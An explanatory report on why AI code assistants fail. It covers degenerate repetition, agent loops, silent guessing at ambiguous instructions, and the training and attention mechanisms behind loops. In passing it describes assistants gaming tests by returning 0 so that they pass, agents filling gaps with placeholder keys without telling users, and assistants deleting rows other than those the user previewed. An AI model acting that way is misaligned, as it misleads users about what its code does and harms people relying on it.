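# How AI code assistants fail: repetitive output, silent guessing at ambiguous instructions, and mixed interpretations

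## How code assistants produce code, and when an error is unlike a human one

An AI code assistant is a program that writes or changes code in response to instructions in ordinary language. Simple ones suggest the next few lines inside an editor. Others, such as Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex, take a request, read the project's files, edit them and run the result. Each is built on a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text and code.

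Code assistants make many of the mistakes that programmers make, such as wrong loop bounds and forgotten special cases. They also make a few that seem odd for a system that can write working software. An assistant may repeat the same line or action until it reaches a length limit, which is called degenerate repetition. When an instruction has two reasonable meanings, it may follow one without mentioning the other, or write a program in which one part follows the first meaning and another part follows the second. The way models generate text partly explains all of these errors.

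### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are each a word or part of a word. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the text, and the computation starts again. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2025), in *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?*, write the probability of a whole sequence as a product:

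$$\Pr(t_1,\ldots,t_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(t_i\mid t_1,\ldots,t_{i-1})$$

Every token therefore depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. The model can only add tokens, not delete them. Many current models write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they produce it in the same way.

There are several ways to pick the next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one. The usual alternative is to draw at random, with a setting, the temperature $\tau$, that controls how much chance enters. If the model gives candidate token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, its probability is

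$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose the text so far is `for i in range(` and the model has only two possible continuations, `n` with score 2 and `len` with score 1. At temperature 1, the model picks `n` 73% of the time. At temperature 2 it picks `n` 62% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99%. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which is what "temperature zero" means.

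Suppose an instruction has two readings, and the model assigns a probability of 60% to the token that begins one and 40% to the token that begins the other. Greedy decoding follows the first reading every time, and the finished code doesn't show that the second was nearly as probable.

### What training rewards

Developers first pre-train a model, adjusting it over an enormous collection of text so that it gives high probability to the token that actually came next. This objective does not measure whether the text is correct or helpful. OpenAI's original Codex, a 2021 model that shares its name with the company's later coding agent, was an early demonstration of the consequences. OpenAI trained it on public code from GitHub, where programmers store and share their work, and much of that code has bugs.

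*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced Codex, describes an experiment with 158 short Python problems, each preceded by three worked examples. The example solutions were all correct in one version, while in another each contained a subtle, common bug, such as an off-by-one error, which often lets code run but makes the answer wrong. The examples solved other problems, so their bugs were irrelevant to the task. At a temperature of 0.2, Codex still wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider in larger models. Adding a comment that told the model to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs helped only a little.

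The same model did better after correct examples, so lack of ability cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers' explanation was that a model trained to continue text will continue confused code with more confused code. They also considered whether the model did worse because the bugs were unfamiliar input, but thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of code with similar bugs. This version of Codex had none of the later training that shapes current assistants, so the size of the effect does not carry over to them.

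The paper proposed training on human preferences as one remedy, and this has since become standard. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. For code, developers add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. The model attempts a task, tests run on the result, and training raises the probability of output that passed.

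Tests give a precise signal, but only about the behaviour they cover. For example, if a function fails to look up a price in a database, it can crash, or it can catch the error and return 0. Returning 0 passes a test that checks only for crashes, but the shop then charges nothing for the item. Training on that test would favour returning 0 over crashing.

### From a model to a coding agent

A model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns it into a coding agent. The harness combines the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools into one text and sends it to the model. The model's output may contain a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to, for example, open a file or run a command. The harness carries out the tool call, appends the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces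 a final message or the harness reaches a limit on steps.

The results that come back let an agent correct itself. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) compared models with and without access to a compiler, the program that translates source code and reports errors in it. Without one, syntax errors made up about a third of the models' errors. Access helped most when the error message gave the faulty line and the problem, because the agent could then make a specific repair. Vaguer messages, such as those caused by code in the wrong programming language, helped less, but that error still became 43.6% less frequent.

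A compiler can report a missing bracket. It has no way to report that the user meant something else.

### Unclear instructions

The request "remove old users from the table" is ambiguous, meaning it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different code. If the table stores when each account was created and when its owner last logged in, "old" could refer to either date. "Remove" could mean deleting the rows permanently or moving them to an archive, so there are four possible combinations. The request is also underspecified, meaning it leaves out information needed to do the task correctly. Even someone who knew that "old" referred to the last login and "remove" meant archive would still need a cut-off date.

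An assistant given an ambiguous instruction can look for the answer in the project, where an existing archive table would be a strong hint. It can also ask the user a question whose answer would change what it does next, or choose a reading and state the assumption. Choosing a reading without asking or telling the user is silent resolution. If the assistant shows the user a preview of accounts with no recent login, then deletes rows by creation date, it has blended two incompatible readings and deleted a different set of accounts from the one the user approved.

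### A criterion for errors unlike a human programmer's

An error can reasonably be called unlike a human one if it is much rarer in human work on the same task, or if a person with the same instruction, files and tools would notice it. Looking odd is weak evidence on its own, because an odd-looking error may be common among people too.

Endless repetition easily meets the second part, since a person who has typed the same line five times knows it. The original Codex is an example of the first part. Its developers tested it on chains of simple text operations, such as putting a string in lower case or reversing the order of its words. Each extra operation cut the share of correct programs by a factor of about two to three, whereas a programmer who can chain two such operations can generally chain four.

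People also paste code they have not read and settle unclear requests by assumption. Evidence from outside programming supports the view that people and models make some similar errors. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, studied wrong answers from more than 1,700 people and four configurations of reasoning models to puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. For each wrong answer, the researchers started from a program for the correct rule and searched for small edits that would reproduce the mistake. They succeeded for about half the errors in each group. Both people and models tended towards rules that were too simple or that fitted only some of the examples. Settling on the first plausible reading of a request looks like a similar error.

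So the assumption itself is often one a human programmer might make. Assistants differ in how often they make such assumptions, whether they are aware of them, and whether they disclose them. A programmer who decides that an "old" account is one with no login for a year usually knows this was a decision, can explain it if a colleague asks, and may well note it in a comment. An assistant can produce identical code with no sign that there was anything to decide. The person relying on the code can correct a stated guess in a moment, but may discover an unstated one only after a customer's account has been deleted.

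In *Architectures of Error*, Chacón Sartori (2025) instead distinguishes human errors from model errors by their cause. Human errors come from limits of memory, attention and reasoning, while model errors come from statistical prediction. Chacón Sartori also argues that only people can recognise and revise a mistake by their own standards. The distinction by cause may be true as philosophy, but it makes every model error unlike every human one, even an off-by-one error that both make, so it cannot identify the unusual cases. The point about correction is more useful here, because an agent that repairs its code after a failed test relies on a standard that somebody else supplied, and an unclear instruction often comes without one.

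### What comparisons have found

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that model errors differ from human errors in two ways. Human errors cluster at the edges of a person's knowledge, whereas model errors turn up almost anywhere. People also tend to say "I don't know" when they lack the knowledge to answer, whereas a model is as confident when wrong as when right. Schneier and Sanders argue from examples and do not measure either pattern.

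The first claim is poorly supported for code. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested models on programming-contest problems and found that their ratings varied more across problem types than those of human contestants. Models did well where a known template applied and poorly where the solution needed a new observation or careful handling of special cases. Their errors did cluster, but on different kinds of problems from human errors. The claim about confidence is better supported, since the models often gave confident justifications for wrong answers.

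Zheng and colleagues also examined 125 failed submissions from OpenAI's o3-mini and 125 from people of similar rating, line by line. The model made more errors in the idea than people did, and fewer in the implementation. Models also often failed on the sample inputs in the problem statement. A contestant would normally run those before submitting, but the models had no terminal, so some errors that a person would notice can be attributed to the harness.

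The best evidence on defect rates comes from comparing code that people and models wrote for the same tasks. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that models wrote from the same descriptions. In Python, automatic checkers flagged unused parameters about 27,000 times in the human code, 33,000 times in ChatGPT's, 112,000 times in DeepSeek-Coder's and 213,000 times in Qwen2.5-Coder's. They flagged the human code more often for accessing parts of a program that convention marks as internal, about 202,000 times compared with 7,000 for ChatGPT. Some of these differences probably reflect the set-up, since the models could not see the surrounding project and wrote functions about half as long, which leaves more parameters unused.

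Those are older models. Improta and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, on 600 especially error-prone tasks. Its code had 933 defect findings, compared with 947 for the human versions, and the boilerplate pattern was gone. It still did worse on security, with at least one security finding on 30.2% of tasks, compared with 22.7% for the human versions. An error that distinguishes one model's code from human code may therefore not distinguish a later model's.

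Error rates also differ between products. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys written directly into the code in 2.2% of human pull requests (batches of changes offered to a project) and 0.9% of agents'. The rate was 3.3% for Claude Code and 0.5% for Codex and Cursor. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs back to the changes that introduced them and found that the share of such changes in agents' pull requests fell over time, though only one quarter-to-quarter drop was statistically significant.

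Other studies suggest similarities between code models and people. Abdelsalam and colleagues compared how improbable a code model rated each token with recordings of programmers' brain activity, and both measures rose at the same confusing spots. *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (2022) found that Codex's output shifted towards anchors in the prompt, much as people's judgements do. In *A Deep Dive Into Large Language Model Code Generation Mistakes*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2024) classified errors by GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder. About 30% were wrong or missing conditions, which are also familiar mistakes among programming students.

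The kinds of bugs that agents and human maintainers notice are harder to compare. *PROBE* (2026) sorted the bugs that agents found and those that maintainers fixed into 33 types. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings and 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. The maintainers concentrated on inputs that the software handled incompletely and on faults in its public interface. They may fix what users complain about, so this is weak evidence of which bugs they can notice.

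### Nine failure patterns in whole applications

Much of what goes wrong in a longer project does not show up in isolated functions. In January 2026, Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, published a list of failures found in whole applications. Its members built more than 15 applications with five tools (Claude, Cline, Cursor, V0 and Replit), in the versions current in November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns.

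| Pattern | The lab's example |
|---|---|
| Interface does not match the request | A calendar appears as one vertical line instead of a grid |
| State management | A task dragged down a to-do list ends up in the wrong place |
| Business logic | A 10% discount for orders over $40 goes to single items over $40 |
| Data management | The agent passes the wrong one of two ID numbers to an update |
| External services | The agent uses a placeholder key instead of asking for the real one |
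| Security | Ordinary users receive answers from a private administrators' codebase |
| Repeated code | Two functions each contain the same set-up code |
| Codebase awareness | The agent rewrites an algorithm that an existing library provides |
| Error handling | The screen stays on "Generating…" while the error goes to a hidden log |

The lab did not have programmers build the same applications, so the list cannot show which patterns are rarer in human work. Several look like the work of a hurried developer. The placeholder key is different, because someone who types in a fake key knows that it is fake and that the feature will not work until a real one replaces it. In the lab's journal application, the call failed and the user saw a stock sentence, "Today was a good day…", instead of a summary of the entry. The agent had filled an ordinary gap in the instructions without telling the user.

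Repeated code, as the lab uses the term, also appears in human projects. It consists of near-identical functions that each do their job but that a tidier programmer would merge. Degenerate repetition is a separate failure in which the further copies add nothing.

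## Forms and frequency of repetition in code and in agents' actions

Degenerate repetition can involve anything from a single digit to an entire function. In *Code Copycat Conundrum* (2025), Liu, Li and colleagues sorted repetitive code from language models into 20 patterns. Seven occur within a line, such as a number like `9999999999` or a variable name that grows into `map_size_reverse_size_reverse`. Another seven involve whole lines, including test statements, comments and assignments. The other six involve blocks of several lines, most often a complete function that the model defines repeatedly.

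Repetition sometimes stops by itself, as when a model puts a few too many copies of the same number in a list, but it often continues until the model reaches its length limit. The copies may be identical or vary slightly, as in a long series of tests that each use a different number.

### Structural repetition

A model can also get stuck without writing the same line twice. Suppose it is writing code that turns exam marks into grades:

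```python
if mark >= 90:
    grade = "A"
elif mark >= 80:
    grade = "B"
elif mark >= 70:
    grade = "C"
```

The assistant may keep adding branches for 60, 50 and 40, and then for 0, −10 and −20, until it reaches its length limit. Each branch has a new number and letter but the same syntax: `elif`, a condition, a colon and a body.

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation*, call this structural repetition. Their definition first converts the code into the sequence of grammatical elements it consists of, $r_1, r_2, \ldots$ A stretch of $\ell$ elements is a structural repetition if the next $\ell$ elements match it:

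$$r_{i+\ell}=r_i \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in the stretch}$$

The grading code already meets this definition with its two `elif` branches, though nothing is wrong with it. The definition therefore covers repetition in general, and a programmer still has to judge whether the later copies add anything. Dong and colleagues give an example in which the copies clearly add nothing. At temperature zero, CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, kept adding `elif` branches, and each one made another more probable. Only a small part of the repetition they found in model-written code was exact copying. Most of it was structural, so a check for identical lines would miss most cases.

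### Three measures of repetition

Liu and colleagues used three measures, all running from 0 to 100:

$$\text{rep-3}=100\left(1-\frac{\text{distinct three-word sequences}}{\text{all three-word sequences}}\right)$$

$$\text{rep-line}=100\left(1-\frac{\text{distinct lines}}{\text{all lines}}\right)$$

$$\text{sim-line}=100\left(1-\frac{\text{groups of similar lines}}{\text{all lines}}\right)$$

Here is a short function followed by four tests:

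```python
def is_between(x, low, high):
    return low <= x <= high

assert is_between(1, 0, 10) == True
assert is_between(2, 0, 10) == True
assert is_between(3, 0, 10) == True
assert is_between(3, 0, 10) == True
```

The last line is an exact copy of the one before it. Five of the six non-empty lines are distinct, so rep-line is 100 × (1 − 5/6), or about 17. If the model had copied the last line 40 more times, rep-line would have reached 89.

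Sim-line is higher because it also counts near-copies. The method ignores punctuation, which leaves six words in each test. Any two of these tests differ in at most one word, so their similarity is at least 5/6, or 0.83. This is above the threshold of 0.8, so the four tests form one group. The function's two lines each form their own group, so the six lines make three groups and sim-line is 50. Rep-3 for the same code is about 32.

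### Results for 19 open models

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to 19 open models, which anyone can download and run. The models came out between January 2023 and April 2024 and had from 1.1 billion to 34 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The researchers used three benchmarks, or fixed sets of problems: HumanEval in Python (164 problems), its Java version (161) and MBPP (974 short Python problems). Each model received the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, then wrote code by greedy decoding within a window of 512 tokens.

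The averages for the two Python benchmarks combined were:

| Source of the code | rep-3 | rep-line | sim-line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | 3.3 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| WizardCoder 15B (lowest of the models) | 4.4 | 1.3 | 8.1 |
| CodeLlama 13B (highest of the models) | 47.2 | 35.7 | 61.0 |

WizardCoder's programs were almost as varied as the human ones, and slightly more varied by sim-line. CodeLlama's average of 47.2 could come from a mixture of clean programs and endless loops, rather than from repeats filling half of every program.

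Liu and colleagues also report that, of the 10,399 snippets that contained repetition, 9,346 (89.9%) exceeded the token limit and were left unfinished.

Much of this repetition probably began after the model had finished the task. Repetition scores were generally lower on problems with longer human solutions, which leave fewer of the 512 tokens to fill. The models most often repeated functions and tests, which are natural to write after a finished answer. More programs passed their tests after a repair tool, DeRep, deleted the repeats, so some outputs must have already contained a working solution. An editor that cut off the output at the end of the function would have hidden many of these loops from the user.

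Measured by rep-3, 18 of the 19 models produced less repetition on the Java version of HumanEval than on the Python version.

### Effects of model size and instruction tuning

Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models tend to repeat themselves less. They also say that instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good answers, generally helps. Their own figures are more mixed. These are the rep-3 scores on the two Python benchmarks for each base model and the versions that developers tuned from it:

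| Base model | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | 47.2 | 23.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 17.3 | 20.5 |
| DeepSeekCoder 1.3B | 14.4 | 34.9 |
| DeepSeekCoder 6.7B | 12.0 | 29.8 (own tuned version), 5.3 (Magicoder) |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 11.5 | 35.5 |
| StarCoder 15.5B | 15.0 | 4.4 (WizardCoder) |
| StarCoder2 15B | 41.4 | 44.2 |

Tuning lowered the score in four of the nine comparisons and raised it in five. One tuned version of DeepSeekCoder 6.7B repeated itself more than twice as much as the base model, and another less than half as much. The content of the tuning seems to matter more than whether a model was tuned at all. The test may also have disadvantaged some tuned models, because it gave them the start of a function to continue, whereas developers usually tune models to answer chat requests.

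Model size predicts scores equally poorly across families. The smallest DeepSeekCoder scored lower than the largest CodeLlama, which is about 26 times its size. StarCoder2 15B scored far higher than its predecessor, which is almost the same size.

### How far the results apply to newer models

All 19 models are more than two years old, and greedy decoding makes endless repetition more likely. Dong and colleagues tested CodeLlama 7B at different temperatures on prompts chosen because they led to repetition, so their figures do not measure how often loops occur in ordinary use. Temperature had a large effect. With greedy decoding, the model never stopped before the length limit. On benchmark prompts, it stopped before the limit 3% of the time at a temperature of 0.2 and 58% of the time at 0.8. On prompts from real projects' code, the figures were 5% and 77%.

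Low temperatures can still cause problems in much more capable models. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends leaving the temperature at its default of 1.0, because lower values may lead to looping or worse performance. Loops also occur in the reasoning that models write before they answer. In a post on Google's forum, *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, a developer reported such loops in 3–5% of requests when sending more than 100 prompts at once. The loops continued until the model reached its limit of 16,000 or 32,000 tokens. This rate reflects one customer's experience under heavy load and is not a general failure rate.

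Scores from short benchmark problems are also hard to compare with everyday code. Liu and colleagues collected 5,000 completions from a tool that a company's programmers were using, in languages including Java, Go and Python. Rep-3 averaged 20.0, about six times the human figure on the benchmarks. Running the repair tool on these completions lowered the average only to 18.6, so most of the repetition that rep-3 counted remained. Much of it may have been the ordinary similarity of neighbouring lines in working software.

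Research on the models of 2026 has concentrated on coding agents, where the usual concern is repeated actions.

### Repeated actions by coding agents

An agent can get stuck repeating actions even when it writes every command correctly. It may keep reopening the same file, rerunning a failing command, or retrying a fix that has already failed. Repetition is also a normal part of programming. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), a benchmark in which agents build whole projects from written descriptions, found that strong models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 often alternated between editing code and running tests. Weaker models tended to move between listing folders and reading files, often without editing anything.

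*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) uses a strict count of repeated command failures. A failure adds one to the count only if the same command failed immediately before it. If command A fails twice, command B fails, A succeeds, and then A fails again, the count is one, for the second failure of A. The final failure does not count because A had just succeeded. The paper uses this count as one of six measures to compare agents across 143,209 runs by 117 models. The count is easy to automate, but it misses an agent that keeps retrying a hopeless fix with a small change each time.

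Agents very often reread files. *CORVUS* (2026) found that 834 of 3,207 file reads by Claude Sonnet 4, or 26%, were of files the agent had already opened. Kimi K2.7, a newer open model, reread files an average of 10.9 times per task in runs of about 37 steps, according to *CliffCompaction* (2026). In *TraceLite* (2026), 41.75% of the tool results that GPT-5.6-Luna received overlapped with another result in the same run. Different actions sometimes produced the overlapping results. In one run, two different commands returned the same list of code changes.

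These figures are weak evidence of how often an agent was stuck, because an agent can have good reasons to read a file again. *CORVUS* lists several: the file may have changed, the agent may be checking its own edit, or the earlier copy may be far back in a long context (the text that the harness sends to the model).

The harness can also cause rereading. To save space, some harnesses discard old tool results during a long task. *CliffCompaction* compared three such methods and found that Kimi K2.7 reread files 3.8 to 5.0 more times per task than with the full history. When the harness summarized the old results instead, the increase was 2.35. Less rereading is not necessarily better, though, since a summary may leave out a detail the agent needs, and the agent may not go back to check.

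### How often agents get stuck

*SWE-smith* (2025) measured how often two models issued the same command many times in a row on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and SWE-agent-LM-32B, a smaller open model trained for the study on Claude's successful attempts. More than 25% of the smaller model's attempts contained a series of at least ten repeated commands, compared with under 4% of Claude's.

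The count ignored what came after the command's name, so an agent that viewed ten different parts of a file also counted as repetitive. File views made up 73% of the longest series. The smaller model ran at temperature zero, which may have increased its repetition. Runs with a series of ten failed 89% of the time, but this doesn't show that repetition caused the failures. Simple measures in the harness reduced repetition but didn't increase the number of tasks solved, which suggests that many of these agents were already failing when they began to repeat themselves.

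Agents can get stuck even after finding the right file. *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* (2026) summarises earlier research in which agents had identified the file that needed changing in 72–81% of failed runs. Failed runs were still longer than successful ones. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) summarises another study of three agents, which found that in failing runs the agents repeated cycles of actions without adapting to the results.

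In *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), a benchmark of longer programming tasks, GPT-5 read the last 20 turns of each failed run and chose one main reason for the failure. Among runs that ended without a submitted solution, it labelled these as stuck in a loop:

| Model | Runs stuck in a loop | Runs without a submission | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 101 | 298 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67 | 339 | 19.8% |
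| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | 178 | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 7 | 335 | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 394 | 1.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 220 | 0.0% |

In a typical loop of this kind, the agent kept reading files and searching for keywords without starting a change. Claude Sonnet 4's high figure shows that larger models also had this problem in 2025. But the runs were limited to 50 turns and $2, and some agents may have been reading slowly, rather than looping, when the money ran out. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 17.6% of the tasks under these limits and 42.7% in the paper's main results, which list no cost limit. The figures are also approximate, because the percentages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table.

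Two studies from 2026 found a similar gap between stronger and weaker models on Terminal-Bench or a related benchmark, in which agents complete tasks by typing commands. *CLI-Universe* (Hua, Yao et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 to choose the main cause of each failure. Repeated steps were the main cause in 0–7% of failed runs by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with 23% for a 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers had trained themselves. The four stronger models failed mainly because they did not check their work properly.

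Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, found that repeated steps were among the most common problems in failed runs by GLM-5.2, one of the strongest open models, and were even more common in those by two models with 9 billion parameters. This seems to conflict with Hua and colleagues' finding, but Suvarna and colleagues recorded every problem in a run, whereas Hua and colleagues recorded only the main cause of failure. A strong model may therefore often repeat steps during a failed run but fail for another reason.

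An agent can do more work without repeating itself more. Badertdinov and Golubev compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at different effort settings, which control how much the model reasons. The average number of actions rose from 31.3 at the lowest setting to 54.4 at the highest, and more than half of the increase went into exploring and reading the project. The number of actions after the last successful edit or passing test, a rough sign of wasted effort, was 6.1 at the lowest setting and 5.6 at the highest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

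### Loops in released products

In August 2025, PC Gamer reported that Google's Gemini, after repeatedly failing to fix a user's coding bug, produced a long series of apologies and then the words "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads AI products at Google, called it an "annoying infinite looping bug" that the company was working to fix, but his statement did not explain the cause. A reply in a later thread on Google's forum, *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, gave a possible cause for another kind of loop, in which an agent runs into an unexpected error in its environment and keeps trying to repair it.

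In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes this to a change to the harness on 26 March. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation as a record of why it made each edit or tool call. Anthropic's engineers decided to clear this reasoning once when a session had been idle for more than an hour, so that the session would resume faster.

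After the harness first cleared the agent's earlier reasoning, a bug made it do so again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of why it had taken its earlier steps, and users saw repetition and odd tool choices. The bug affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

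The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. It caused problems only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, so the engineers took more than a week to find the cause. They fixed the harness on 10 April. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in which the agent repeated itself.

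## Why a model gets caught in a loop

When a model has written the same line five times, it computes the next token from text that includes all five copies. In nearly every language model that researchers have tested, this makes a sixth copy more likely. This effect, called self-reinforcement, explains why a loop seldom ends by itself. The first repeats are harder to explain, and the best evidence on them comes from mathematics problems and artificial puzzles, not from code.

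### Each repeat makes the next more likely

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues brought wide attention to the problem. They had GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, continue the openings of 5,000 web pages. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations got stuck repeating a phrase, compared with 0.28% of human texts. Drawing tokens at random from the model's full probability distribution cut the figure to 0.22%, but the text was often incoherent.

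Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each copy already in the text, for the vast majority of phrases they tried, including random ones. They conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so a human writer's next word is often not the most predictable one. If so, a procedure that always takes the most predictable word will produce text that differs from human writing, even when the model's probabilities are good.

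Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, measured the effect on whole sentences. Take "I love oranges." A model that has read only "I love" gives "oranges" some modest probability. If the text already contains the full sentence once, the probability after the second "I love" is usually higher. For a sentence of $L$ tokens with $n$ earlier copies in the text, they averaged this over every token:

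$$\mathrm{TP}_n=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Pr(x_l\mid n\text{ earlier copies},\,x_1,\ldots,x_{l-1})$$

They repeated each sentence up to 100 times and fed the result to a 750-million-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia articles. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of the tokens. With more copies, the average token probability rose almost continuously until it levelled off. It rose faster and higher for sentences the model initially rated as likely than for strings of random tokens. This matters for greedy decoding because it produces sentences the model already rates as likely.

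*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports an even stronger effect in larger models. Repeating "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1. Repetition raised the probability of even random strings from nearly zero to nearly one.

Such a loop is hard to leave, even with some randomness in sampling, because a small rise in the probability of repeating each token can make repeating the whole line much more likely. Suppose a line has ten tokens, and each has the same probability of matching the previous copy. At 0.9 per token, sampling reproduces the whole line about 35% of the time. At 0.99 it does so about 90% of the time, and at 0.999 about 99%.

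The effect also occurs in speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) tested models that listen and talk at the same time by inserting the word "purple", which had not come up before, and counting how often the model said it in the next 20 seconds. More insertions led to more repeats. In loops that arose without insertions, the word that came to dominate was already becoming more frequent before the loop began.

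### The role of training data

Self-reinforcement describes what a trained model does but doesn't explain why training produces it. People very rarely write the same sentence twice in a row, and Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02% in their Wikipedia data. But people often repeat words and phrases.

Li, Lan and colleagues argued in *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) that models learn to repeat themselves from the ordinary repetition in their training text. They sorted the texts in each of five datasets by repetitiveness, split each dataset into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text, and they amplified the repetition more than tenfold.

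A correlation like this could have other causes, so the researchers also intervened in training. Their method, repetition dropout, hides many of the repeated phrases in a training text from the model, which then has to predict the next word without them. A control run hid the same number of words chosen at random. They scored the output with rep-2, the two-word version of the rep-3 measure:

| Training on Wikipedia articles | rep-2 of the output |
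|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 47.05 |
| Random words hidden | 38.33 |
| Repeated phrases hidden | 9.78 |
| Human text | 3.56 |

The control shows that hiding arbitrary words would not have worked as well. Li and colleagues conclude that self-reinforcement is a by-product of learning from repetitive text, because the model trained with repetition dropout no longer fell into endless loops.

The same model also became worse at predicting real text, because copying is useful for prediction. An article about generals keeps using the word "general", and a model that copies it from earlier in the article will often be right. When the researchers hid the earlier mentions of such topic words, an ordinary model became much worse at predicting the later ones. Copying is probably even more useful in code than in prose, because a variable's name has to be identical every time it appears.

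Li and colleagues also tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on different sets of instructions and answers. Tuning on a set with little repetition cut rep-2 from 47.79 to 15.08, and tuning on a more repetitive set built from Wikipedia raised it to 54.10. This is weaker evidence than the dropout experiment because the two sets also differed in other ways, but it fits the mixed effects of instruction tuning on code models.

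Training data can't be the whole explanation, though. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared models that different groups had trained on the same collection of text. Each test gave a model two random tokens, took its most probable next token, and repeated this step with only the last two tokens as input. In Pythia 160M, 43% of the starting pairs led to one token repeating forever, compared with 5% in GPT-Neo 125M, a model of similar size. The gap between the two families persisted in versions several times larger.

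Most of these models drifted towards the same token, a line break, but they differed in whether one line break led to another. Something other than the text and the model's size must determine this. The comparison can't identify it, because the model families also differ in training schedule and other choices. The test is also very different from normal use, and nine tokens of preceding text are enough to change the outcome. Vera Zúñiga notes that a comparison of finished models cannot refute an experiment that altered the training.

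### Circuits that copy earlier text

Nearly all current language models contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. Some of them, called induction heads, specialise in copying. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates them with a text that mentions Michael Jordan and later reaches the word "Michael" again. Copying takes two steps:

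1. A head in an early layer adds to each token information about the token before it. "Jordan" now carries a trace of "Michael".
2. At the second "Michael", an induction head in a later layer finds the token with that trace and raises the probability of "Jordan".

The same mechanism would help a model complete `total_` as `total_price` because that name appeared further up, but it can also sustain loops. Once a line has appeared in full, the circuit can repeat it by supplying the token that followed each one last time, then start the line again.

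Researchers worked out this circuit in a model with only two layers, but the mechanism is more complex in larger models, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) describes copy-suppression heads, which counteract induction heads by lowering the probability of text that has already appeared. One theory, summarised in *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), is that loops occur when induction heads come to outweigh all the other heads.

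The induction heads that copy a line and cause loops also let a model learn from examples in its instructions, so developers can't remove them without harming that ability. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, switched off induction heads in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads. The model saw ten labelled examples and had to say whether a new string, such as `XHXH`, followed the pattern. Switching off just three of these heads cut its success at recognising patterned strings by about 75 percentage points on the letter tasks.

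Doan and colleagues also studied "repetition neurons", smaller units that become more active once a loop starts. They suggest that induction heads detect the pattern and these neurons then make the model repeat it. The evidence for this is patchy, since *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found the two kinds of component in similar layers of Gemma-2B but no strong alignment between their layers in Pythia or LLaMA.

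Work on newer models has made a single "loop circuit" look less likely. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Google's Gemma 4 models, which often loop when producing long factual lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts. In one attempt, the first 47 entries were mostly right and every entry from 48 to 88 was "Volans".

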